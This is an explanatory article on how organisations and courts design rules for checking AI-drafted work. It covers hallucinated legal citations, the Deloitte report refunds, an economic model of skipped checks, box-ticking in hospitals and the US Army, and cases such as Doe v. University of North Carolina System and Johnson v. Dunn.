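# Verification logs, second reviewers and spot audits: how to design rules for reviewing AI output

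## Rules that require people to review AI output

A review rule is an organisation's or court's requirement that a person check AI output before anyone uses or files it. Such rules spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when office workers began to draft letters, reports and legal arguments with generative AI, software that composes new text on request. The software writes just as fluently when the content is false. Its best-known fault is the hallucinated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist, often with plausible names, a date and a page number. Reviewers can't detect such a reference from its wording, so they have to check outside the text whether the source exists.

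Courts have written many of these rules. The US Court of Appeals for the 10th Circuit posted one of the newest in November 2026. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that filers must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. Law firms also have their own rules, partly because the American Bar Association concluded in 2024 that lawyers must review AI output, including citations, before they submit it to a court. Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld (2026), in *Verify, Guide, Train*, advise every firm to adopt a policy that requires staff to verify AI output, tell the supervising lawyer that they used AI, and attest periodically that they are using it properly. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, reports that Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge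 for hallucinated citations that reached the court despite the firm's AI policy and a second review.

Outside law, a hospital may require a doctor to read an AI-drafted note before it enters a patient's record, and a software team may require a programmer to read and test AI-written code before release. Small businesses may check AI output without a written rule. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. The workers generally found drafting easier than making a draft defensible enough to send to a client, which could mean finding a real source when the AI's reference had failed, or deciding not to use AI for certain jobs.

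One well-documented failure involved the consulting firm Deloitte. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte's Australian firm, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment. A welfare academic noticed errors and told a journalist, who put them to the department. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. A corrected version, the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), replaced the original on 26 September. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, just over a fifth of the fee, and the department says the substance of the review stands.

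In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for failing to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". So the firm had a review rule, but nothing in the finished report showed the client whether anyone had checked the references. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes similar faults in Deloitte's A$166,000 study of university mergers for the government of Western Australia. Critics found nonexistent references in it, and journalists then found that it gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they add up to A$659 million. In both cases, outsiders found the faults after publication.

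### What a reviewer has to catch

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-made errors. *AI Hallucination Cases* distinguishes fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases, each of which takes a reviewer more effort to check than the one before. A single filing can contain all three. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, all from lawyers who had done their research with ChatGPT.

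A reviewer can catch a hallucinated citation by looking it up in a database of real decisions. Cat Casey, a legal technology specialist, puts the search at 30 seconds in TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI*. Software can do most of this work because it needs no legal judgement. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record and flags those it cannot find. A person then has to check the flagged citations, since no database is complete. The same method works on scientific papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone.

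The reviewer has to start the lookup from a record the AI did not produce. When the court and the opposing side challenged them, the lawyers in *Mata* submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Looking up the source will not expose an invented quotation if the source is real. The reviewer must open the source and search for the words. This is slower, and omissions or altered words in the quotation complicate the search, but the answer is still close to a yes or no.

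The hardest error to catch is the misused source, a real source that does not support the claim that cites it. The reviewer has to identify the point for which the brief cites the case, find the relevant passage, and read enough around it to know whether the court decided the point, mentioned it in passing, or repeated an argument it went on to reject. Hicks says "a careful read of the cited case" catches this error and warns that the lookup tool does not test for it. An AI model can try this reading too, but a review rule still makes a person responsible for the result.

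Inventing quotations and misusing sources are separate errors, and correcting the first can leave the second in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his court filing did not exist. He filed a new version without the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. The lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

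Some faults have nothing to do with citations. Hicks points to tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case would notice. As models improve and hallucinated citations become rarer, more of a reviewer's useful work will probably be finding these hard-to-spot faults, which looking up a source won't reveal.

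### How many errors courts have found

Charlotin's database is the usual measure of AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 149 decisions in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Mukunda gave the figure as 1,333 in April 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the newest count, 2,334 on 23 November 2026, from an interview with Charlotin. Most of the decisions concern people who represented themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

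An error enters Charlotin's database after somebody has noticed it, a court has found or at least implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and Charlotin has come across the decision. He also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Casey told TechNewsWorld that courts do not routinely verify every citation, and that fabricated authorities slip through most easily when a case settles or the other side cannot afford to check. The database therefore gives a minimum count but not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written text or how many bad citations went unnoticed. Yin's audit of scientific papers comes closer to a rate because it examined every reference in a large body of work, rather than only those that drew complaints. It also found that journals and preprint sites had stopped only a fraction of the hallucinated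 citations.

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits mostly better AI models and tools, and he does not regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts. He may well be right about the trend, but part of the fall could be due to delays in finding cases. The 2026 cases total 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin must have found many of the older decisions months after the courts issued them, and the counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way. The count would also fall if errors shifted from hallucinated citations to misused sources, which opponents and judges are less likely to spot.

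### Four designs and two questions

Review rules differ in what evidence of checking they require. A bare sign-off is a signature, tick or certificate in which the reviewer states that the check is done, without providing evidence. Most court certificates are of this type. A verification log records each item the reviewer checked, the source they checked it against, when they checked it, and their name. Four-eyes review, which banks also call maker-checker, requires a second person to approve the work before release. A spot audit is a re-check of a random sample of finished work. An organisation can combine these methods, for instance by keeping logs and auditing a few each month.

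For each of these designs, we can ask whether the check took place and whether it found the errors. People often treat these as one question because a hallucinated citation in a finished document looks like proof that nobody checked. That is a fair guess, since a citation is so easy to look up. A misused source is much weaker evidence that nobody checked, because the reviewer may have opened the case, read the page and misunderstood it.

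A little arithmetic shows why the questions need separate answers. Let *c* be the share of citations that the reviewer really checks, and *d* the detection rate, meaning the share of errors present that the reviewer finds in the citations checked. If errors are as common among the skipped citations as among the rest, then

share of errors stopped = *c* × *d*

A reviewer who checks half the citations and finds 90% of the errors in them stops 45% of all errors. A colleague who checks every citation but finds only 45% of the errors stops just as many. Counting the errors left in the finished work would not distinguish the two, though the first reviewer is skipping half the job and the colleague needs more time, better training or a second reader. A rule that requires checking every citation would double the first reviewer's share of errors stopped, to 90%, but would not help the colleague, who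 already checks them all.

### A law firm as running example

An imaginary law firm makes the designs' costs easier to compare. The firm files 1,000 briefs a year with 40 citations in each, or 40,000 citations in total. Checking one citation takes a lawyer five minutes and costs the firm $25, or $300 an hour. These are round numbers chosen for comparison. Five minutes is enough to look up a case, find the quotation and read the passage around it, but not to study a long judgment in full.

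| | Per citation | Per brief | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1 | 40 | 40,000 |
| Lawyer's time | 5 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | about 3,333 hours |
| Cost | $25 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

So one full check of everything the firm files costs $1 million a year and takes roughly the working time of two lawyers. Just looking up each citation, at Casey's 30 seconds apiece, would take about 333 hours and cost $100,000. This would catch the hallucinated citations but miss nearly all the invented quotations and misused sources. The other $900,000 pays for opening and reading the sources.

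That is also the part of the work a busy lawyer has most reason to skip. A lawyer who runs the 40 lookups and signs without opening any of the cases spends 20 minutes on the brief and saves three hours. Under a bare sign-off, the signature looks the same whether or not the lawyer opened the cases.

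## Box-ticking: when a skipped check goes unnoticed

Box-ticking means producing the evidence a rule asks for, such as a signature, a completed log or a colleague's initials, without doing the check that the evidence should prove. A lawyer who signs the certificate without opening the cases is box-ticking, even if all 40 citations in the brief turn out to be correct. Box-ticking does not require bad intent. For example, a lawyer might ask the chatbot that wrote a brief whether its cases are real, believe the answer and sign. This is still box-ticking because the lawyer has checked nothing outside the AI's own text, though training would probably do more good here than a fine.

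### Honest error, open non-compliance and triage

A reviewer who does the check but misses the fault has made an honest error. Honest error is harder to distinguish from box-ticking when the reviewer does only part of the check, as nurses often did in a study of three children's wards in the north of England. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) draws on 230 hours of observation and on interviews with staff and parents. Most medicines on these wards required two nurses' signatures and an independent check, in which the second checker works from the original source without seeing the first checker's result. The nurses usually did a primed check instead, in which the first checker shares information that can sway the second. One nurse would show a colleague the bottle and name the drug and the volume,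 and the colleague would say yes or no.

Suppose the volume is wrong, and the colleague looks at it and says yes without having read the prescription. This is box-ticking, because she had nothing to compare the volume with and signed for a check she did not do. If she had read the prescription herself and misplaced a decimal point, it would be honest error. A workable test is whether the reviewer's actions could have exposed the fault. Some cases are still awkward, such as the tired lawyer who opens a judgment and takes in nothing. This is better described as a bad check than a skipped one, but an outsider would struggle to tell them apart.

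Open non-compliance means leaving the check undone and saying so. A lawyer who sends a partner a brief marked "citations 31 to 40 not checked" has broken the rule but deceived nobody, and the partner can find someone to finish the job. Sutherland and colleagues describe a less clear-cut case. Managers had introduced a barcode system to confirm that each child got the right drug at the right time, but printers failed, staff borrowed the laptops for other work, and spilled medicine made labels unreadable. One nurse overrode the scan and signed manually to avoid delaying a patient's care. If the system records the override, the nurse has broken the scanning rule openly. But the manual signature implies that the nurse checked the medicine by eye, so a nurse who skips that check too is box-ticking.

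Triage means leaving out the checks that matter least to spend the time elsewhere. A nurse who had given a child the same dose for three shifts saw no need to repeat the whole process: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This is reasonable for the prescription, but Wednesday's check would not catch somebody picking up the wrong bottle on Thursday. Even if the risk is tiny, two signatures for a check that nobody repeated are box-ticking. If the nurses noted that they were relying on Wednesday's check, it would be triage, and a manager could then disagree with them. Similarly, a lawyer who has cited a case in a dozen briefs could write "read in March, not reopened" in the log.

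An organisation can also specify in the rule which items need fewer checks. The hospitals had lists of medicines that only one nurse had to check, but the nurses found the lists arbitrary. One pointed out that an inhaler needed one check on its own but two with a spacer attached, the tube that helps a child breathe in the drug.

### The reviewer's choice

The standard economic account of rule-breaking comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everybody else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it extends easily to skipped checks.

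Let *c* be the cost of checking and *f* the cost of faking the evidence. Let *q* be the chance that somebody discovers a skipped check, and *F* the penalty that follows. A reviewer who checks pays *c*. A reviewer who fakes pays *f* for certain and *F* with probability *q*, which makes an expected cost of *f* + *qF*. A self-interested reviewer therefore checks when *c* ≤ *f* + *qF*, or

*c* − *f* ≤ *qF*

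The left side is the effort the reviewer saves by faking a check, and the right side is the expected penalty. Becker's essay has no term for the effort of faking (its *f* is the punishment), but review rules need one because some kinds of evidence are much easier to fake than others.

In the imaginary law firm, checking a 40-citation brief costs $1,000. The smallest penalty that makes checking worthwhile depends heavily on the other two terms.

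| Cost of faking (*f*) | Chance of discovery (*q*) | Saved by faking (*c* − *f*) | Smallest sufficient penalty (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| $0 | 20% | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| $800 | 2% | $200 | $10,000 |
| $800 | 20% | $200 | $1,000 |

The penalty includes everything the reviewer stands to lose, such as clients, reputation and money. Fines alone are far too small to deter skipped checks. The lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee had to pay $2,500. At a 2% chance of discovery, that is an expected cost of $50, the price of checking two citations. If faking a check costs nothing, a $2,500 penalty is enough only when at least 40% of skipped checks are discovered.

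Skipping only the slow part of the check is even more tempting. A lawyer who does the 40 lookups but doesn't read the sources still saves $900 and is less likely to be caught, because the lookups remove the nonexistent cases. If the chance of discovery falls from 2% to 0.5%, the penalty has to reach $180,000 before reading the sources is worth the $900.

Each design changes different terms of the inequality. A bare sign-off leaves *f* near zero and *q* dependent on opponents and judges, so it works mainly through *F*, because a court can punish a false certificate. A verification log raises *f*, since a reviewer who skips the check has to invent 40 plausible entries, and it also raises *q* if somebody compares the entries with the sources. Four-eyes review raises *q* if the second person opens the sources, but if they just sign, the first reviewer only has to spend the extra time it takes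 to ask them. A spot audit raises *q* directly.

In this inequality, doubling the chance of discovery has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but Becker shows that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. Those who dislike risk respond more to the penalty, and those who enjoy it respond more to the chance of getting caught. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly think the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and he cites statistical work on seven serious crimes in the US that mostly agrees with them. These findings may not apply to lawyers, though, and field evidence on audits is more relevant.

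Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves it from one person to another. Becker's model therefore implies that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the best policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously. A law firm has little scope to do this, because it can hardly collect $50,000 from a junior lawyer, and dismissing one is expensive for the firm too. Becker accounts for such costs by looking for the policy that minimizes the total of the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. That policy will usually leave some offences unprevented. By the same reasoning, a firm should tolerate some skipped checks if stopping them would cost more than the errors they let through.

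The inequality also holds only if fakers alone pay the penalty. A court or an employer may also punish a reviewer who did the check and missed something. If *h* is the chance of that, the condition becomes *c* − *f* ≤ (*q* − *h*)*F*. With free faking, a 2% chance of discovery and a 1% chance that an honest reviewer is punished, the penalty needed to deter faking doubles to $100,000. A firm that punishes bad citations equally, whether or not the lawyer checked them, therefore gives its lawyers less reason to check.

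### Trust, pride and habit

Outsiders usually learn of a skipped check by noticing an error, so *q* depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If one brief in ten contains a bad citation and outsiders notice one in five of those, *q* is 2%. If a better model reduces faulty briefs to one in a hundred, *q* falls to 0.2% and the necessary penalty rises to $500,000, although skipping a check also does less harm because fewer briefs are faulty.

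Reviewers who trust the AI too much behave as if this improvement had already happened. They expect no errors, so checking seems pointless to them and skipping a check seems to carry little risk. Raising the penalty will hardly change their behavior, because they think they have almost no chance of incurring it. Showing them errors that colleagues have found in similar work may be more effective.

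Professional pride works in the opposite direction. Becker puts willingness to break the law into a catch-all variable and suggests that education might increase "law-abidingness". Pride could be added to the inequality as a term *m*, the amount a reviewer would pay to avoid signing a false statement, making the condition *c* − *f* − *m* ≤ *qF*. A lawyer for whom *m* is $1,000 checks the brief even if nobody could find out. Many lawyers are presumably like this, and for them the penalties in the table are far higher than necessary.

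However, pride may also change when the rule changes. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Michael Power (2019) cites behavioural studies in which excessive control crowded out people's good motives. If a firm's new audits raise the expected penalty by $200 but make its lawyers feel so distrusted that *m* falls by $300, the firm will get less checking than before.

In the inequality, every check is also a fresh decision with a known cost. The nurses were mostly following a routine, and hourly pay reflected little of what a check required of them. Each nurse looked after four to eight patients and often had to answer the door or the phone as well, so other work had to wait during a check, and an independent check took a second nurse away too. A primed check took a few seconds, and the only witness was the colleague who had also signed. The nurses told Sutherland and colleagues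 that they lacked the time and people for independent checks, and some thought the checks pointless for familiar medicines.

No law requires two nurses for medicines taken by mouth. One nurse responsible for medication safety had asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the two-nurse rule for these medicines, but it refused. Sutherland and colleagues call the resulting process "performative at best". They did not measure how many medication errors it let through, and they describe the wider evidence on second checks as equivocal.

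### More requirements than hours

A penalty cannot make reviewers do a check they have no time for. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes this problem in the US Army. A 2002 study at the Army War College found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012 the Army's inspector general examined companies at 16 locations as they went through the cycle that prepares units for deployment, and found that companies could not complete all their mandatory training and paperwork at any of them.

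Yet the reports going up the chain of command showed nearly full compliance. Wong and Gerras talked to scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many began by denying that they had ever reported anything false, and usually hinted otherwise only after about 20 minutes. One captain described how a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take a 15-minute online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. This took as much course time as doing it honestly, but the squad didn't have to get nine people to the few available computers. An inspector checking the certificates would have found nothing wrong, because the course had really issued them.

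Adding signatures did not help much either. Army rules require officers to receive face-to-face counselling within 30 days of the start of a rating period and every quarter after that, and three people must initial or sign a form confirming it. According to Wong and Gerras, the quarterly sessions very seldom happen, and tens of thousands of forms a year contain false information. It is normal to invent the dates, as long as they don't fall on a weekend. The three signatures don't prevent this because all three people find it easier to sign than to hold the meeting.

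The people who received the reports often knew the data were unreliable. Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the compliance data, and one had sent in inaccurate figures himself in an earlier post. In the inequality, *q* was high but *F* was close to zero, because hardly anybody wanted to act on what they knew. An organisation gains nothing from getting better at discovering skipped checks if it then ignores the ones it finds.

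Wong and Gerras argue that repeated false signing leaves officers "ethically numb". An officer may feel a twinge the first time, but eventually signs just to get through the bureaucracy. Wong and Gerras add that it is easier to tick a false box on a checklist than to lie to a superior's face. Still, officers reported some things truthfully. One said that reports calling for the evacuation of casualties were prompt and accurate, and contrasted them with reports whose purpose nobody could explain to him. Each officer decided privately what had to be reported accurately, and their judgments differed. Some thought it harmless to leave out an accidental weapon discharge, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline.

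The inequality leaves out the officers' third option, which was to admit that the work was not done. Let *r* be the penalty for admitting it. Once time has run out, a self-interested reviewer fakes the evidence if *f* + *qF* is less than *r*. In the Army *r* was high. One officer said that a commander who truthfully reported 85% would look like a failure beside all the others who had somehow managed everything. An organisation in this position can raise the penalty for faking, but it can also lower the penalty for admitting unfinished work, which takes fewer resources and lets it see where the work is falling behind.

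Wong and Gerras similarly recommend that the Army cut the number of requirements, check minor matters by sampling or auditing instead of asking for an officer's word, and accept an honest report of 85% compliance in some areas. Their evidence comes from conversations rather than a survey, so it can't show how common false reporting is, but the evidence for the shortage of training days doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

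The imaginary law firm could create the same problem with its own budget. If it allows 2,000 hours a year for checking that takes about 3,333, its lawyers can do only 60% of the work to the required standard, however severe the penalty, and the firm can only influence whether they admit that the rest fell short.

### When the evidence becomes the goal

In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999), a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument that demands for evidence can distort the work itself. Power contends that people came to expect more from audits than audits could deliver, and that audits often have unintended and harmful effects on the organisations that undergo them. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, reports that Power had argued in an earlier paper that auditors were moving from examining the work to examining an organisation's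 own system for monitoring it. A law firm would make this mistake if it audited its verification logs by checking only that every field was filled in.

A case study of Power's research for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, reports that in risk management, risks that were easy to audit got more attention than difficult and complex ones. AI review is prone to the same bias. If a firm judges its reviewers by the number of completed entries, they may complete 40 lookups perfectly but do very little reading.

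Maltby is unconvinced by Power's larger thesis. She objects that he declines to define audit, which lets him count almost anything with that name as evidence. She also thinks he leaves out the people who would benefit from audits that worked, such as employees and creditors who could have lost less if auditors had warned them in time. Her examples include a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that revealed lethal dangers to workers making Nike products in Vietnam. It is a good counterexample because the auditors reported on the work itself and the company did not welcome the result. Like Maltby's creditors, the clients of a law firm or consultancy depend on checks they cannot see.

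Power has accepted some of the criticism. In *The audit society* (2000), a journal article reconsidering his argument, he agreed that many of his claims needed more empirical support. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he discusses three weaknesses that critics had raised: a focus on the UK, a tendency to choose cases in which the effect was already present, and no account of the mechanism. Case selection also limits what the US Army example can show about other workplaces, because earlier reports had established that the Army was overloaded before Wong and Gerras began their interviews.

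Power's 2019 article explains how people who repeatedly assemble an audit trail, the records that let someone else trace what happened, come to treat those records as plain facts about performance, even when they know how much the records leave out. They then extend the practice to new areas. But Power also argues that records can give a value visibility and practical force that it would otherwise lack. A verification log could do this for checking. A partner who sees from the logs that each brief takes over three hours to check has a reason to schedule that time, whereas a signature doesn't show how long the check took. The log could also become one more form to fill in, particularly if nobody compares its entries with the sources.

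## Bare sign-off: what a signature shows

A signature on a reviewed document makes a named person responsible for it and serves as evidence that this person checked it. A bare sign-off assigns responsibility well, but it is weak evidence that the check took place.

A signed statement shows who signed and what they vouched for, which is what a court or an employer needs to know to hold someone responsible. This is true even if the signer did no work. The signature is weaker evidence that the signer checked anything, because it looks the same when they skip the check. Its strength as evidence depends on how reluctant people are to sign something false, which the reader of a brief usually can't judge.

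One could reply that most professionals are very reluctant. How far this helps is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of briefs that lawyers really check, and *s* the share of unchecked briefs that they sign anyway. If lawyers sign every brief they check, then

share of signed briefs that a lawyer checked = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*)

Suppose lawyers check 60% of their briefs and sign all of those. If they also sign a tenth of the unchecked ones, 94% of signed briefs have been checked, so a signature is strong evidence of a check. If they sign half of the unchecked ones, the figure falls to 75%. If they sign them all, it is 60%, the same as a reader would have guessed without signatures. A court that rejects briefs without a certificate pushes the share of unchecked briefs that are signed towards 100%, since a lawyer who has run out of time must sign falsely, admit the problem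 or miss the deadline. The requirement may still persuade more lawyers to check, but the court can't tell from the signatures whether it has.

### Doe v. University of North Carolina System

In June 2024 seven judges of the federal court in western North Carolina issued a standing order on AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks such orders. The order lets lawyers use AI for research only if it is part of one of four named legal databases. With every brief, they must certify that a lawyer, or a paralegal under the lawyer's direction, has checked each statement and citation. The check must cover whether each source supports the point, so a lawyer who has only looked up the cases can't truthfully sign.

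Fred DeVore and Rob Wilder signed these certificates while representing a plaintiff suing the state university system under the name Jacob Doe. In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina ordered everyone who had drafted or signed the plaintiff's briefs to explain why it should not punish them (*Doe v. University of North Carolina System*, 2025). The order lists two cases that appeared not to exist, quotations that were not in the cases cited for them, misdescribed rulings, and irrelevant cases. The briefs also lacked page references and wrongly attributed a decision to the Fourth Circuit, the region's appeals court. The university's lawyers had already pointed out some of these faults.

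At a hearing nine days later, DeVore and Wilder admitted the errors and offered to warn other lawyers in an article for the state bar's journal. The article appeared in summer 2026, and Chief Judge Martin Reidinger then had to decide whether it was enough. The law professor Eugene Volokh quoted the article and the ruling at length in Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge*.

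DeVore had shown a draft to two lawyers outside the case who were experts on the legal issues. They sent back several paragraphs of argument with quotations and citations, and he put them in his brief without checking them. In the article, he wrote that he had truthfully certified that he did not use AI to write the brief. Reidinger answered that DeVore had also certified that somebody had checked every citation, when nobody had.

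The cases Wilder cited were real, but the quotations, which he took from a commercial legal research program, were not. "I checked the cases but not the quotes," he wrote. Reidinger rejected this description too. In his view, a lawyer has not checked a case until confirming that it contains the quotation or supports the point, and an inquiry that leaves out the quotations is never reasonable.

The certificates made it clear who was responsible. DeVore could not shift the blame to the experts, and he did not try. The judge could compare what DeVore had signed with what he had done. But the certificates were worthless as evidence of checking. The briefs looked the same as if they had been honestly checked, until the other side looked up the cases. By then the errors had affected five briefs, and DeVore and Wilder had to use their two reply briefs to deal with the mistakes instead of arguing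 for their client.

Reidinger complained that the article played down what had happened, giving it only three paragraphs. He still sanctioned neither lawyer, citing their long and exemplary records and good faith. He thought they had mainly failed to understand the new tools.

Other lawyers have made Wilder's mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) describes a New York case in which the lead lawyer confirmed that the cited decisions were real and relevant, but nobody compared the quotations with the originals word for word. Berman's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026) reports on a Connecticut lawyer who wrote a brief himself and then asked AI tools to suggest improvements. He knew about hallucinations and looked up every case, but he did not adequately check the quotations or page references. The court fined him $3,500 and referred him to a grievance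 committee.

Berman also describes *Smith v. Polk Co.*, an August 2026 case in the same North Carolina court as *Doe*. A lawyer had run her briefs through LexisNexis software that analyses citations, but they still contained fabricated quotations. The court said software could not replace the lawyer or paralegal whom the standing order requires. It did not punish her, but warned it would next time.

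All these lawyers did part of the job, but a bare certificate has no place to record which part. Some may sincerely have believed that looking up a case counts as checking it. A certificate with separate lines for whether the source exists, whether the quotation is accurate and whether the source supports the claim would prevent that misunderstanding and add almost no work. A lawyer could still tick all three lines without doing the checks.

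### Johnson v. Dunn

Assigning responsibility is harder when several people work on a document. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the law firm Butler Snow filed two motions for a former head of Alabama's prisons. Frankie Johnson, the prisoner suing him, objected that five citations in the motions looked fabricated. Judge Anna Manasco searched for them and could not find them either.

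William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two of the arguments and added five citations without looking up any of them. He admitted that this broke the firm's policy. Cranford corrected grammar and typing errors in the additions, then signed and filed the motions. He did not know that the citations came from ChatGPT, and he did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added.

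William Lunsford, the partner who led the group, did not read one of the two motions. He skimmed the other on a Sunday evening, looking mainly at the facts and headings, and approved it within about 15 minutes of receiving it. He did not check the citations because Reeves had already reviewed the document. Looking up all five citations would have taken two and a half minutes at 30 seconds each.

In both *Doe* and *Johnson*, a lawyer who signed had not used the AI and did not know that someone else had. A certificate about the signer's own use of AI is little help here, because the signer can truthfully deny using it and still file a hallucinated citation. It is more useful to have the signer certify that somebody has checked the citations, wherever they came from.

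Manasco held Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford responsible, but a signature alone was not enough for her to do so. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. The rule does not apply to motions about discovery, the stage when each side gathers evidence, and both of these were discovery motions. Manasco called this exception an unintended anomaly. She had to rely on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She found that the complete lack of checking met this standard for all three lawyers.

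Two other lawyers' names were also on the motions. Daniel Chism had received copies of the drafts but had not worked on them, and Cranford had included Lynette Potter by mistake. Manasco released them both. A printed name is therefore poor evidence of responsibility unless the person agreed to its inclusion. Butler Snow had let individual lawyers decide whose names to include. A firm that relies on sign-off needs a stricter rule and should tell junior lawyers that they must check whatever they sign, even if it comes from a partner.

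In earlier, similar cases, courts had mostly imposed fines of $500 to $5,000. Manasco decided that these had failed as a deterrent. If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". The number of cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because judges see only the lawyers whom the fines did not deter, and more lawyers were using AI every month. Nobody knows how many checks lawyers would have skipped without the fines. But the inequality also suggests that fines of this size are too small.

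She reprimanded the three lawyers publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to their licensing authorities. They also had to give a copy of her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. A review of the group's other filings had found no more hallucinated citations, which helped persuade her not to suspend them. She released the firm without a sanction because it had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023 and responded seriously to the failure.

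Manasco distinguished this conduct from honest error. She noted that typing mistakes happen despite a lawyer's best efforts, and that people can reasonably disagree about what a case means.

### What other certificates promise

Ontario's certificate covers less than North Carolina's. Since December 2024, anyone who files a factum (a written legal argument) must certify that they are satisfied that every authority in it is authentic, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to the Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024). Read literally, this covers hallucinated citations but not misused sources. Law360 Canada's *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts* describes a factum that cited a real case but quoted words nobody could find in it. The lawyer admitted that he had confirmed that certain cases existed without reading them. On a narrow reading, a lawyer who did this could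 truthfully sign the certificate.

Shafabakhsh (2026), in *What Ontario's authenticity certificate does not certify*, discusses a lawyer whom Ontario's Law Society Tribunal suspended for six months, partly over a factum with four defective authorities, three of which did not exist. A promise of authenticity clearly covers those three, but not necessarily the fourth.

The narrow wording does make a false certificate easy to prove, because a case either exists or it doesn't. In *Ko v. Li*, Justice Myers of the Ontario Superior Court ordered a lawyer who had relied on hallucinated cases to attend a hearing on whether she was in contempt for breaking the certification rule, according to Mondaq's *Deterring AI Hallucinations*. He also thought her duty went beyond the certificate. The University of Alberta's *Selected Canadian Legal Decisions and Directives Regarding Generative AI* quotes him as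 saying that lawyers obviously have to read cases before submitting them. The requirement also doesn't keep uncertified work out of court. In a 2026 Ontario Superior Court of Justice decision, a lawyer admitted that he had misdescribed his authorities in five paragraphs of a factum and had left out the certificate.

Canada's Federal Court requires a document with AI-generated content to disclose this in its first paragraph, but does not require a promise that anyone checked the content (*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings*, 2024). The court calls compliance almost non-existent, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reports that the court had more than 24,000 filings in immigration alone in 2024.

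Chief Justice Paul Crampton said in Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* that when a speaker at a legal conference asks who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands. Yet very few lawyers, he said, have filed a declaration. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a lawyer can use AI for research or other work without putting its text in a court document. Still, more than a handful of filings very likely contained AI text.

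Lawyers have a reason not to declare AI use. Crampton told National Magazine that opponents may examine citations much more carefully when they know AI was involved. The court has promised not to think less of a filing because of a declaration, but it can't promise that for the other side. A certificate that everyone has to sign avoids this problem because signing it doesn't reveal who used AI.

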